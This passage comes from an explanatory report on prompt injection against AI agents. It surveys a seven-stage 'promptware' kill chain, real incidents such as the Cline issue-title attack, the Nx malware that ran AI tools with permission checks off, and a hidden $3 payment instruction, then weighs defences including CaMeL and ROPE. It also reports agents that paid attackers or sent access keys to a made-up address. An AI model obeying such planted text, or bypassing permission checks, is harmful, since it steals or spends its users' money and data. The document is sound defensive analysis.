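Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for such attacks. They call prompts that behave like malicious software "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages. They adapted the idea from the cyber kill chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe intrusions into computer networks. The table shows how they classify EchoLeak and the calendar study.

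| Stage | What happens | EchoLeak | Calendar study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | Email | Invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | Automatic mixing of the email with internal data | Delayed tool call |
| Reconnaissance | The payload has the model find out what it can reach | None | None |
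| Persistence | The payload survives beyond one output | Stays in a source that Copilot searches | Stays in the calendar |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | None | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | None | Other applications on the device |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | Stolen data | Control of devices, surveillance |

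An attack can skip stages, but command and control requires persistence because the attacker can't keep sending orders to a model that no longer retains the first one. An attack can persist through hostile text that a later search retrieves or through false entries in an assistant's memory.

Brodt and colleagues looked for these stages in 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. No attack had more than five. Only two had command and control through prompts alone. In one of them, Reprompt, Copilot repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker's server.

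The stages fit the calendar study well, because the planted text took effect only after a trigger and then reached other applications. They fit EchoLeak less well. Brodt and colleagues define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, but for EchoLeak they count Copilot's normal behavior of putting mail and documents in the same context. They also count an email that stays in a mailbox as persistence, so almost any attack on an assistant that searches mail would count as persistent. Under a stricter count, EchoLeak has two stages, getting the attacker's text into Copilot and getting data out.

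The Copilot Studio flaw is a useful check on the survey's reported rise in the number of attack stages, because its details became public after the survey period. The attack had three stages: an injection through a form, a false system message that resembles privilege escalation, and data theft. If the agent acts as soon as someone submits the form, the attack doesn't need persistence. A serious attack in 2026 could therefore still be short, and part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more elaborate demonstrations as assistants gained memory and tools.

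An application that allows more stages of an attack is not necessarily at greater risk. Brodt and colleagues reason that an application without memory or links to other systems carries less risk than one that allows every stage. That is true of attacks that spread, but the bracket thief needs only one email and one payment. The kill chain is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of risk. At each stage, the furniture company could ask what would stop an attack that had got that far. It would probably find that it had plans for the first stage and few for the rest. Published defences are similarly uneven, as Brodt and colleagues found many against the first two stages, three each against command and control and lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance.

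### Limits of disclosures as evidence

Researchers choose which products to attack, and a few people publish many of the attacks. Johann Rehberger published 12 of the 36 attacks in the survey. Nassi, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the papers behind three of the nine attacks with five stages. A product that appears often in such a list may be unusually weak, or it may be popular and easy for researchers to obtain. Failed attempts rarely get published, so disclosures don't show how often attacks succeed.

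Many of the researchers also sell protection against attacks. Aim was offering its clients interim safeguards when it announced EchoLeak, and CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-21520* lists a report that Capsule had launched with $7 million to secure AI agents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an instinctive suspicion of researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls Zenity's sobering. Zenity attacked its own replica of an agent McKinsey had built, so it proved a weakness in the platform but not in McKinsey's system. A commercial motive is a better reason to doubt claims about how much a flaw matters than to doubt the demonstration itself, and a vendor's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real.

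Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) notes that Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, partly because an employee had to click a link. Varonis says Microsoft's own maximum severity rating was also critical. Severity scores describe what an attack could do and what it requires, but a company would still have to work out how much of its own data the assistant can reach.

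Vendors usually fix a flaw before its details are published. This protects customers but prevents anyone else from repeating the attack on the original product, and it leaves the vendor as the main source on whether criminals found the flaw first. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so its statement about whether attackers used EchoLeak is better evidence than one customer having no record of an attack, but outsiders can't check it. Few customers would have had anything to report, because the attack was designed to hide its source from the victim.

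Some flaws never enter the public CVE catalogue. When Capsule published its findings in April 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Studio flaw had a CVE number, but Salesforce had not issued a number or a public advisory for PipeLeak. A count of CVE entries would therefore make Microsoft look worse than Salesforce, although the two flaws were very similar. A company that relied on the catalogue would also have received no warning about its lead forms.

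## Attacks and sabotage recorded in real use

Attackers have also subverted products and software packages already in use. The best-documented cases involve programming tools, partly because programmers publish detailed reports of what went wrong, while an accounts department that lost $5,000 to a hostile invoice would have less reason to do so.

### A bug report that led to a false release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, a site where anyone can report a bug by opening an issue. On 21 December 2025, they added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. As Rizwan (2026) explained in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, any GitHub user could trigger this workflow, and Claude could run commands on the machine it worked on. The attack probably ran as follows:

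1. The attacker opened an issue with a title that told Claude to install a certain package before continuing.
2. Claude installed the package, which ran the attacker's code inside the workflow. The workflow had permission to read Cline's code and comment on issues, but not to change the code.
3. The workflow shared a cache, a store of files that saves repeated downloads, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. The attacker filled the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place.
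4. The nightly job loaded the altered files, which sent the attacker the credentials for publishing Cline.
5. Someone used one of those credentials to publish an altered version on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages.

The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes three more attempts to reach the company, none of which got a useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

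By then somebody else had probably used the flaw. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened it on 28 January and closed it about five minutes later. Its title copied a test that Khan had run on a public copy of Cline's code, so the attacker had apparently found the flaw by watching Khan, who was trying to report it. Khan also saw nightly jobs fail between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested cache poisoning. Bargury couldn't recover the code that the package ran, and Khan wrote that he couldn't be sure the attacker had got in through the issue workflow.

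On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials for Cline, and Khan forwarded the claim. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every credential and that an audit of all releases since 21 December had found nothing unauthorised. The audit was correct, but somebody had deleted the wrong npm credential, and the management page Cline used to check showed no active ones. For two weeks after the suspicious failures, the release history stayed clean, although a stranger could probably have published whatever they liked. On 17 February, the altered version appeared on npm and stayed up for about eight hours.

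About 4,000 people downloaded the false release, according to a blog post relayed by LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The release's only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, alongside Cline. Rizwan called the impact low, and Bargury thought the attacker was more likely a bug hunter making a point than a criminal. The attacker could have used the same credential to distribute a program that steals passwords.

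### A destructive prompt that failed to run

In July 2025, a hacker put a prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant with about a million users, that told it to wipe data. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that he did it to warn users about the product's security. The prompt entered the public code repository on 13 July. According to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (mbgsec, 2025), Amazon shipped it in version 1.84.0 of the extension on 17 July, and outside researchers reported a problem on 23 July. Amazon released a clean version the next day.

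AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with broader permissions than it needed. The hacker used it to add malicious code without having to fool a model, and the next release included that code automatically. AWS found that the code reached users but couldn't run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment.

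A sabotaged product was on many developers' machines for six days, and it would have appeared to work normally. The hacker's mistake prevented the damage, and Amazon learned of the tampering from outsiders.

### Malware that used the victims' own AI tools

Nx is a tool for building software, with about 6 million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of several Nx packages on npm. In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner (2025) traces the attack to a workflow that checked the titles of proposed code changes. The attackers put commands in a title, and the workflow executed them with the project's permissions. They used this access to get the credential for publishing Nx.

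The Nx and Cline attacks both began with a malicious title, but the Nx workflow was ordinary code, so its flaw could be fixed completely, as SQL injection can be.

When a developer installed an altered package, a script collected passwords and keys and posted them in a new public repository on the developer's GitHub account. The script also searched the machine for the AI coding tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If the script found one, it started the tool with permission checks turned off and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets.

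Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that about half of the victims had at least one of the tools, though some were not set up properly. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and in many other cases the tool searched only Nx's folder and sent back harmless files. The AI step produced useful results in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian (2025) found a similar rate, with 95 of 366 targeted systems producing the file the attacker asked for.

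The attacker changed the request at least twice during the attack. One version claimed to be part of an authorised security test, which made models refuse more often. He was an adaptive attacker of sorts, but he had only a few hours and could not practise on his victims first.

Little of the harm came from the AI step. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI tools had helped to find, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole leak. Ordinary code collected the rest. More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. Attackers then used stolen GitHub credentials to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 11,168 valid secrets in them.

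The altered packages lacked the signature that proves where a release came from, but npm doesn't block packages without one. Nx's developers noticed the missing signature, and users also alerted them. The packages stayed up for four hours according to Strumpflohner, and just over five according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*. More than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories of stolen secrets, almost 90% of the GitHub credentials in them still worked.

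### A security scanner as the way in

LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, is often part of a harness. Its developers checked their code with a security scanner called Trivy. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers who had compromised Trivy probably used it in March 2026 to steal a credential for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March, they published two altered versions on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

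The altered versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They contained no prompt injection, and the model had no part in the theft. If the furniture company's harness had installed one of these versions, its workflow might have continued to match invoices and prepare correct payments while the thief received the password to the accounting system. Testing the model with hostile invoices would not have revealed the theft.

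An error by the attackers exposed them. Integrity360 (2026) reports that the code kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the research firm FutureSearch, 69 minutes after the first altered version appeared. If the code had used less memory, it could have lasted much longer.

The exposure lasted about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM and about three hours according to Red Sky Alliance (2026). The shorter figure is hard to reconcile with a discovery after 69 minutes, unless PyPI had already acted on some other warning. LiteLLM advises checking for infection if the package was installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without specifying a version. Customers who used its official ready-made image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components.

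### Malicious skills

In early 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 came with instructions to first install a program that was in fact Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords from Apple computers.

VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026) gives a later and much larger total, but ties all 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. These totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one person can upload hundreds of skills in an evening. They are an even poorer guide to the number of victims, because a skill does no harm unless someone installs it.

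ClawHub responded by screening skills with two scanners. Unit 42 (2026) looked again between February and May and found five malicious skills still available. One had 22 megabytes of padding in a text file, probably because many scanners skip large files. Another research group had described that skill publicly in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

Two of the five skills didn't install any malware. One offered advice on banks and brokers. Before every answer, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. The publisher could change this list at any time without editing the skill. The agent then recommended products through links that paid him a commission. A user would get fluent advice and a working link, and would have no obvious loss to report. The other skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet so that he could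 buy a new token cheaply before the agents' activity attracted other buyers.

### Changes by an insider

The best-known insider cases involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May and had avoided the required review.

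Both accounts come from the company, which didn't name the person responsible for the May change, so outsiders can't judge the motive. A few sentences were enough to change Grok's answers, and users noticed because those answers were public and bizarre. If an employee of the furniture company edited the workflow's prompt so that it stopped flagging price mismatches from one supplier, nobody outside would see the output, and each payment would look like all the others.

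### How people noticed

The table covers the four attacks on released software. The times run from the release of the altered version to its removal or replacement.

| Case | Way in | What gave it away | Time available | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | A token with excessive permissions | Reports from outside researchers | About 7 days | None |
| Nx | Commands in the title of a proposed change | A missing signature and alerts from users | 4 to 5 hours | Secrets of more than 1,700 users |
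| Cline | Probably a prompt in an issue title | Failed nightly jobs and an anonymous email, both before the release | 8 hours | An unwanted program on up to 4,000 machines |
| LiteLLM | A credential stolen through a security scanner | A crash caused by the malware | 40 minutes to 3 hours | Unknown |

Several of these attackers drew attention to themselves. Whoever attacked Nx posted the stolen secrets publicly, and the malware shut down some victims' computers when they opened a command window. The person who probably had Cline's credentials wrote to a security researcher about them. An attacker who made fewer mistakes or wanted less attention would be less likely to appear in such a table.

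Victims can fail to notice even a noisy attack. Wiz contacted more than 50 organisations that the Nx attack had seriously affected, and most hadn't known they were affected. Their secrets had been on a public website, but the companies' own logs didn't cover the repositories, which belonged to individual employees.

### Counting hostile text on the web

Researchers can also look for attacks before they harm anyone. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched for phrases common in prompt injections, such as orders to ignore instructions, then had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

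Many of the remaining injections were fairly harmless. They were meant to change an assistant's tone, promote a business, or keep AI agents away from a site. A few were intended to steal data or delete files on a user's machine, but they were crude. Several pages looked like experiments or pranks, and Google saw little sign of attackers using the better methods that researchers had published in 2025.

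The most quoted result is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the count could have gone from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The size of the archive also varies. If it grew from 2 billion pages to 3 billion, the count would rise by half with no change in behaviour, unless Google corrected for that. A rise over three months is a weak basis for a forecast, though Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

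Google's search could have missed the attacks that matter most to a company. Common Crawl leaves out private email and most social media. Searching for common phrases would also miss a polite note saying that a supplier has changed banks. The results show attempted attacks, but not whether any agent read the pages or followed their instructions.

The security company Forcepoint ran its own search at about the same time. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but that Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took them as a sign of organised tools. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing such tools. These would make attempts easier and more numerous, but their development isn't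 evidence that the attempts work.

### A three-dollar fraud

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two live campaigns aimed at AI agents, which Mascellino (2026) summarised in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In one, criminals built a page that looked like software documentation and pushed it up the search rankings. In hidden text, they told any coding agent that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to send the money to a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, attackers imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told agents to treat the false site as the real one.

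Zscaler then tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

The rate of four out of 26, about 15%, doesn't show how often agents in real use would pay, because Zscaler chose the models and a few popular ones may account for most real use. The agent also needs a wallet and permission to spend from it, which Zscaler's test supplied and many companies' agents lack. The campaigns were real, but the four payments took place in Zscaler's test, and the article names no actual victim.

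A $3 charge falls under most spending limits, and a developer who found it might blame the agent's poor judgement and forget about it. A thousand such payments would earn the criminals $3,000, with no single loss large enough for anyone to report to the police.

### Few known losses, and two ways to read them

One practitioner at the security company Sophos described the threat in SC Media (2026) as "still mostly theory." The best-known examples were researchers' demonstrations, and no company had yet suffered a large and widely understood disaster. The article nonetheless urges companies to assume that attackers will subvert their models.

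The recorded cases give this reading some support. Amazon Q's destructive prompt never ran, and Cline's false release installed a legitimate program. In the Nx attack, the AI step added little to what an ordinary script had already stolen. The LiteLLM attackers didn't use a prompt. Criminals who want passwords can still get them by older methods and may see no reason to learn new ones. None of these cases resembles the theft of the $5,000 bracket payment through a hostile invoice.

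Others reply that successful attacks are hard to see and that victims seldom report them. Most of the organisations that Wiz contacted support the first point. But one could use this argument to explain away any lack of evidence, so it needs limits. A company that pays a thief $5 million will notice, and so will its bank, its auditor and probably its insurer. It may keep the loss private, but if hundreds of companies had suffered such losses, some would surely have become public by now.

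The lack of known cases is decent evidence that large payment thefts by prompt injection have been rare, though it comes from a period when fewer companies let agents spend money. It is very weak evidence about stolen price lists, biased recommendations and $3 charges, because victims seldom complain about them.

### Data that would settle it

Companies that run agents for many customers hold the most useful data. Once someone finds a hostile web page, such a company could search its logs for every run that read the page and check whether the agent followed its instructions. If 20,000 runs had read such pages and 12 had followed the instructions, the attack success rate would be 0.06%, measured on real agents with real permissions. If none had, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.015%. Both figures would cover only the payloads that someone had found, and the company could calculate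 them only if its customers let it keep and search the logs.

Payment records could also help. Many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so if the wallet in the $3 fraud used one of them, anyone could count the payments it received. A thousand payments of about $3 would be hard to explain without victims, although some of those victims might be human developers, whom the same site also tried to cheat. If the wallet had received no payments, that would support the sceptics.

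To detect data theft, GitGuardian recommends honeytokens, which are false credentials that trigger an alarm when somebody tries to use them. If several hundred companies put a different honeytoken in each place their agents could read, the alarms would reveal some thefts that the victims had missed. A company whose alarm went off would still need its logs to work out whether an injected prompt, a poisoned package or a dishonest employee had let the thief in.

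When a company reports a fraudulent payment, banks, insurers and police could also ask whether a language model prepared it and what text the model had processed. Otherwise, a furniture company whose workflow paid a thief would probably report ordinary invoice fraud, and nobody would count it as a prompt injection.

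## Designs that limit what a subverted model can do

Nobody knows how often hostile text fools agents in real use, but a company can still limit the damage by assuming that someone will eventually fool the model and having ordinary software decide what the model may do. For example, if an attacker persuades the model to pay a new account, the payment must still pass a check by a program that only compares account numbers.

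### Least privilege, sandboxes and outbound limits

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. The invoice workflow needs to open one mailbox, look up purchase orders and supplier records, search the payment policy and prepare a payment. It doesn't need to send mail, edit a supplier's bank details, release money or run commands, so the harness shouldn't give the model tools for these. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of limit. A fixed rule might keep the agent away from files its user can't open. A rule for a single task allows only the tools and data the task needs. Other rules depend on circumstances, such as one that allows a transfer only to a verified contact.

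Unnecessary access helped the attackers in several recorded cases, including Amazon Q and Cline. Cline's bug-report workflow shared a cache with the job that published releases. Without that shared cache, a hostile bug report would probably not have led to a false release.

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Codex-style agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files, restrictions on the network and a cap on resources. Anthropic's Claude Code has permission modes that range from full autonomy to approval of every tool call. These modes help only if an attacker can't change them. The malware in the Nx attack started its victims' AI tools with the permission checks turned off.

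Outbound limits restrict where a workflow can send data. The furniture company could let its harness connect only to the mail server, the accounting system and the model's provider. Such a list needs maintenance. A researcher was able to buy an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list. Data can also leave through permitted tools. A bank payment has a reference field that the payee can read, and a subverted model could put another supplier's prices there while paying the right amount to the right account. The harness can prevent this by filling in the reference itself.

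None of these measures stops the theft of the $5,000 bracket payment, which uses a tool that the workflow needs.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant text that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

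Users can easily create the combination by accident, because the Model Context Protocol lets them mix tools from different makers and no vendor checks the result. A single tool can also supply all three parts. Willison's example is GitHub's own connector, which could read strangers' bug reports and private code, and publish changes. Almost any web request can serve as the outward channel, including one that loads an image.

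The invoice workflow has private data in its supplier records and untrusted content in every email. It also has an outward channel if the model can send mail, or if the clerk's screen loads images from addresses the model writes. The company needs the emails, and the model needs some of the records, so the outward channel is the easiest part to remove. The company can also limit the private data the model sees by showing it only the records of the supplier whose invoice it is processing.

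The trifecta concerns data theft, so a workflow can pass the test and still be vulnerable to other harm. The bracket thief, for example, can succeed without learning any secrets if the workflow reads his email and can make payments.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers this case by widening the third part. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does. The invoice workflow has all three, so under this rule the clerk must keep releasing the payments.

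The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but two properties can be enough for a serious attack. Suppose the company removes the payment tool, leaving a model with two properties that only reads invoices and supplier records and writes a summary. A planted note can still make the model report that the new bank account matches the records, and the clerk may then pay the thief by hand. An agent with no private data can also do harm if strangers can write its input and it can order goods or post in the company's name.

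Counting properties by session is also risky when the agent has a memory. Suppose one session reads a thief's email and saves a false note about a supplier's bank. A later session reads no email, so it appears to have only two properties, but it still takes in the thief's text through the note. Most useful business agents have all three properties, so in practice the rule often relies on human review, which has its own weaknesses.

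### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed a way to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The design uses two models. A planner takes the user's request and can call tools, while a reader processes outside text and has no tools. For an invoice, it works as follows:

1. The planner receives the clerk's request, with nothing from outside the company. It writes a call to fetch the invoice.
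2. The harness fetches the invoice and stores it under a name, such as "invoice", without showing the text to the planner.
3. The planner asks the reader for the total and the account number in "invoice".
4. The harness stores the reader's answers as "total" and "account". The planner sees only these names.
5. The planner writes a payment call with the two names in it, and the harness fills in the values.

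An instruction in the invoice to forward the supplier list now reaches only the reader, which can't forward anything. But the thief can still put a new account number in the invoice. The reader will return it, the planner will pass it along without seeing it, and the money will go to the thief even though the plan is exactly what the clerk wanted.

Willison has also discussed a lighter pattern that deletes untrusted text once the software has taken what it needs. In an example he quotes from a paper on design patterns, a customer asks a chatbot for a price on a car and slips in an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then removes the customer's message before the model writes its answer. This pattern has the same gap, since a false value the software took from the message remains after the message is deleted.

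### CaMeL, with one invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, closes that gap by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of CaMeL and extends it.

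The planner writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens the invoice. Suppose the clerk types "pay the bracket supplier's invoice if it matches the order". The plan might look like this:

```
invoice = get_invoice("bracket supplier")
billed  = ask_reader("total billed", invoice)
order   = get_open_order("bracket supplier")
record  = get_supplier_record("bracket supplier")
if billed == order.total:
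    prepare_payment(record.account, order.total)
else:
    flag_for_clerk(invoice)
```

A program called an interpreter then runs the plan one line at a time. It accepts only a restricted form of the Python programming language, without features such as open-ended loops that would make a plan hard to follow. Each value gets a label that records its sources and who may read it. The label on "billed" lists the supplier's email as a source, and the label on "record" lists the company's own database. A value computed from others inherits their labels.

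Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that a programmer wrote in advance. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and either allows the call or refuses it and gives a reason. A policy for payments could require that the account and amount come from the company's records.

This design blocks several of the thief's attacks. An order to forward the supplier list does nothing, because the plan has no such step and the planner never sees the email. A new account number does nothing either, because the plan takes the account number from the database. If the planner had by mistake written a plan that got the account number from the reader, the number would carry the email's label and the policy would block the payment.

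The only thing the email still influences is whether the payment happens. Someone could send an invoice with the right total before the brackets arrive, and the company would pay its real supplier too soon. The plan should therefore also check the delivery record.

How well this design works depends largely on how strict the policy is. An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount has passed through untrusted text. The plan above satisfies it because the amount comes from the order. A plan that paid the billed total would always violate it, even when the supplier was honest. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL can also ask for confirmation when a data flow violates a policy, so a violation need not end the task.

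CaMeL checks each call when it happens, which can waste work if the last step of a long plan breaks a rule. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the plan before running it. It turns the plan into a diagram of every state the run could reach, and a standard verification tool searches the diagram for a path that violates a rule. A rule can cover the whole run, such as requiring every invoice the workflow opens to end in a payment or a message to the clerk. If the tool finds a bad path, the planner receives a description of it and tries again. The method treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

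### What CaMeL guarantees

The guarantee about actions is strong but fairly narrow. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call it control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. It means that only the planner determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. The thief's text never reaches the planner, so no wording of the invoice can add a step, even if he has unlimited attempts and the best attacking model available.

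The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the system prompt are trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly, and no attacker has tampered with the interpreter in the way the LiteLLM attackers tampered with a package that many harnesses use. It covers only the list of possible steps, so text from outside can still affect the values in a call and the choice between branches that the planner wrote.

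Policies and labels protect against manipulated values only as well as they are written. A label records where a value came from but can't show that it is correct. If an intruder changes the supplier's account in the company's database, the value is still labeled as coming from the database, and the payment goes through.

The separation also gives some protection against a backdoored model. If the trigger is a product code on an invoice, it reaches the reader but not the planner, and the most the reader can do is return a false value. A backdoor that triggers on a date could still corrupt the plan, and then only the policies could block the resulting actions.

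Information can leak through what an agent does as well as through what it sends. Suppose a plan sends a supplier a reminder only if a competitor's price is higher. Whether the reminder arrives tells the supplier something about that price. CaMeL's strict mode also labels whatever depends on such a condition. In that mode, the bracket payment would depend on the email because of the comparison with the billed total, and a policy could block it even when the invoice is legitimate. *PolicySniff* describes a leak that CaMeL cannot prevent, in which an observer who shares a graphics processor with the model infers its policy settings from the timing of the observer's own programs.

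### When the steps aren't known in advance

A plan written before the agent has seen anything suits invoices, which are all processed in much the same way, but not most other work. Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, argue that an agent in a realistic setting often has to change its plan even without an attacker. A tool may have been withdrawn, or a program may need a component that isn't installed. During debugging, nobody can predict which files the agent will have to open.

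Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so its fixed plan has to include branches for whatever might appear there, such as a request to accept cookies. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for tasks in AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. With these plans, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

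The branches in the plan allowed a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan told the agent to find and close any cookie notice, the reader pointed to the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. A policy on values couldn't help much, because a click's coordinates don't show whether it will close a window or delete a file.

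### FIDES, Progent and ROPE

Later designs try to keep some of this protection while letting the agent adapt. The table compares three of them with CaMeL.

| Design | Who chooses the steps | What the software checks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A planner, once, before the agent reads anything | The sources and permitted readers of each value | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
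| FIDES | A planner, one step at a time, without seeing untrusted results | Labels on values | Tasks whose steps are written in untrusted text |
| Progent | The ordinary agent | Allow and deny rules for tools and their arguments | Wrong values that fit the rules |
| ROPE | The ordinary agent | Whether each sensitive value appears in an accepted source | Free text, and values found only in untrusted text |

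FIDES, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, is closest to CaMeL. It calls the planner again after every step but hides tool results from it. The planner can therefore choose its next action as the task goes on, but it can't follow a checkout page's instructions if it never sees them.

Progent limits an agent's tool calls without changing the agent itself. A language model turns the user's request into a list of rules, such as a ban on listing private code repositories, and ordinary software enforces them. The rules can change during the task based on what the tools return. Xiang and colleagues criticise these updates because the model that makes them reads unrestricted outside text. An attacker can target that model with a payload that gets it to permit the tool calls the attacker wants.

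Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, keep outside text away from the rules while letting the agent read everything. ROPE handles the bracket invoice as follows:

1. Before any task, a model lists every tool that can change something and the arguments that could do harm, and people review the list. For a payment, the account is on it. Each such argument gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
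2. When the clerk types a request, a separate model reads only that request and some trusted facts about the account. It adjusts the rules to fit the task, for instance by requiring the account number to appear in the company's own supplier records.
3. The agent works as usual and reads the thief's email. Ordinary software labels each piece of text by origin, using evidence such as a verified sender's address and ignoring what the text claims about itself.
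4. The agent tries to pay. The software searches the accepted sources for the account number. The thief's number appears only in his email, so the payment fails.

The match has to cover the whole value. For example, approving the address "notevil.com" does not also approve "evil.com", even though the first name contains the second.

Ma and colleagues prove that when a rule restricts where an argument's value may come from, a value that appears only in text an attacker could write cannot reach that argument. They also prove that rewording the attack never changes the decision about a given value. The proofs assume that the platform's records of origin are accurate, that the trusted records contain only values of trusted origin, that the list from the first step is complete, and that the tools are trustworthy. A thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox would be writing from a verified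 address, so a company should not accept bank details from the supplier's email even when the address is genuine.

ROPE doesn't guarantee that the agent picks the right value from a trusted source. If the records contain a $5,000 order for brackets and another order for $12,000, an attacker might get the agent to pay $12,000 for the brackets, since both amounts appear in the records and would pass the check.

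On AgentDyn, where every task depends on some outside instruction, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks without a defence and 22 with ROPE. It completed 11 with DRIFT, which checks actions against an expected plan, 4 with Progent and none with CaMeL. ROPE cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 49.6% to 0.3%. Some of the same researchers had also built AutoDojo, which revises attack payloads. Its payloads barely changed the attack success rate against ROPE, but raised the rate against DRIFT on another model from 7.1% to 28.5%.

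Hiding text from the planner sometimes caused harm. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to send access keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. A defence called PFI had replaced the address with a placeholder, so the planner made up an address and sent the keys there.

The results for ROPE also depended on a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to adjust the rules. With Gemini 3 Flash in that role, attack success rose to 5.8%. Forbidding any change that loosened a default rule cut it to zero, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of the tasks.

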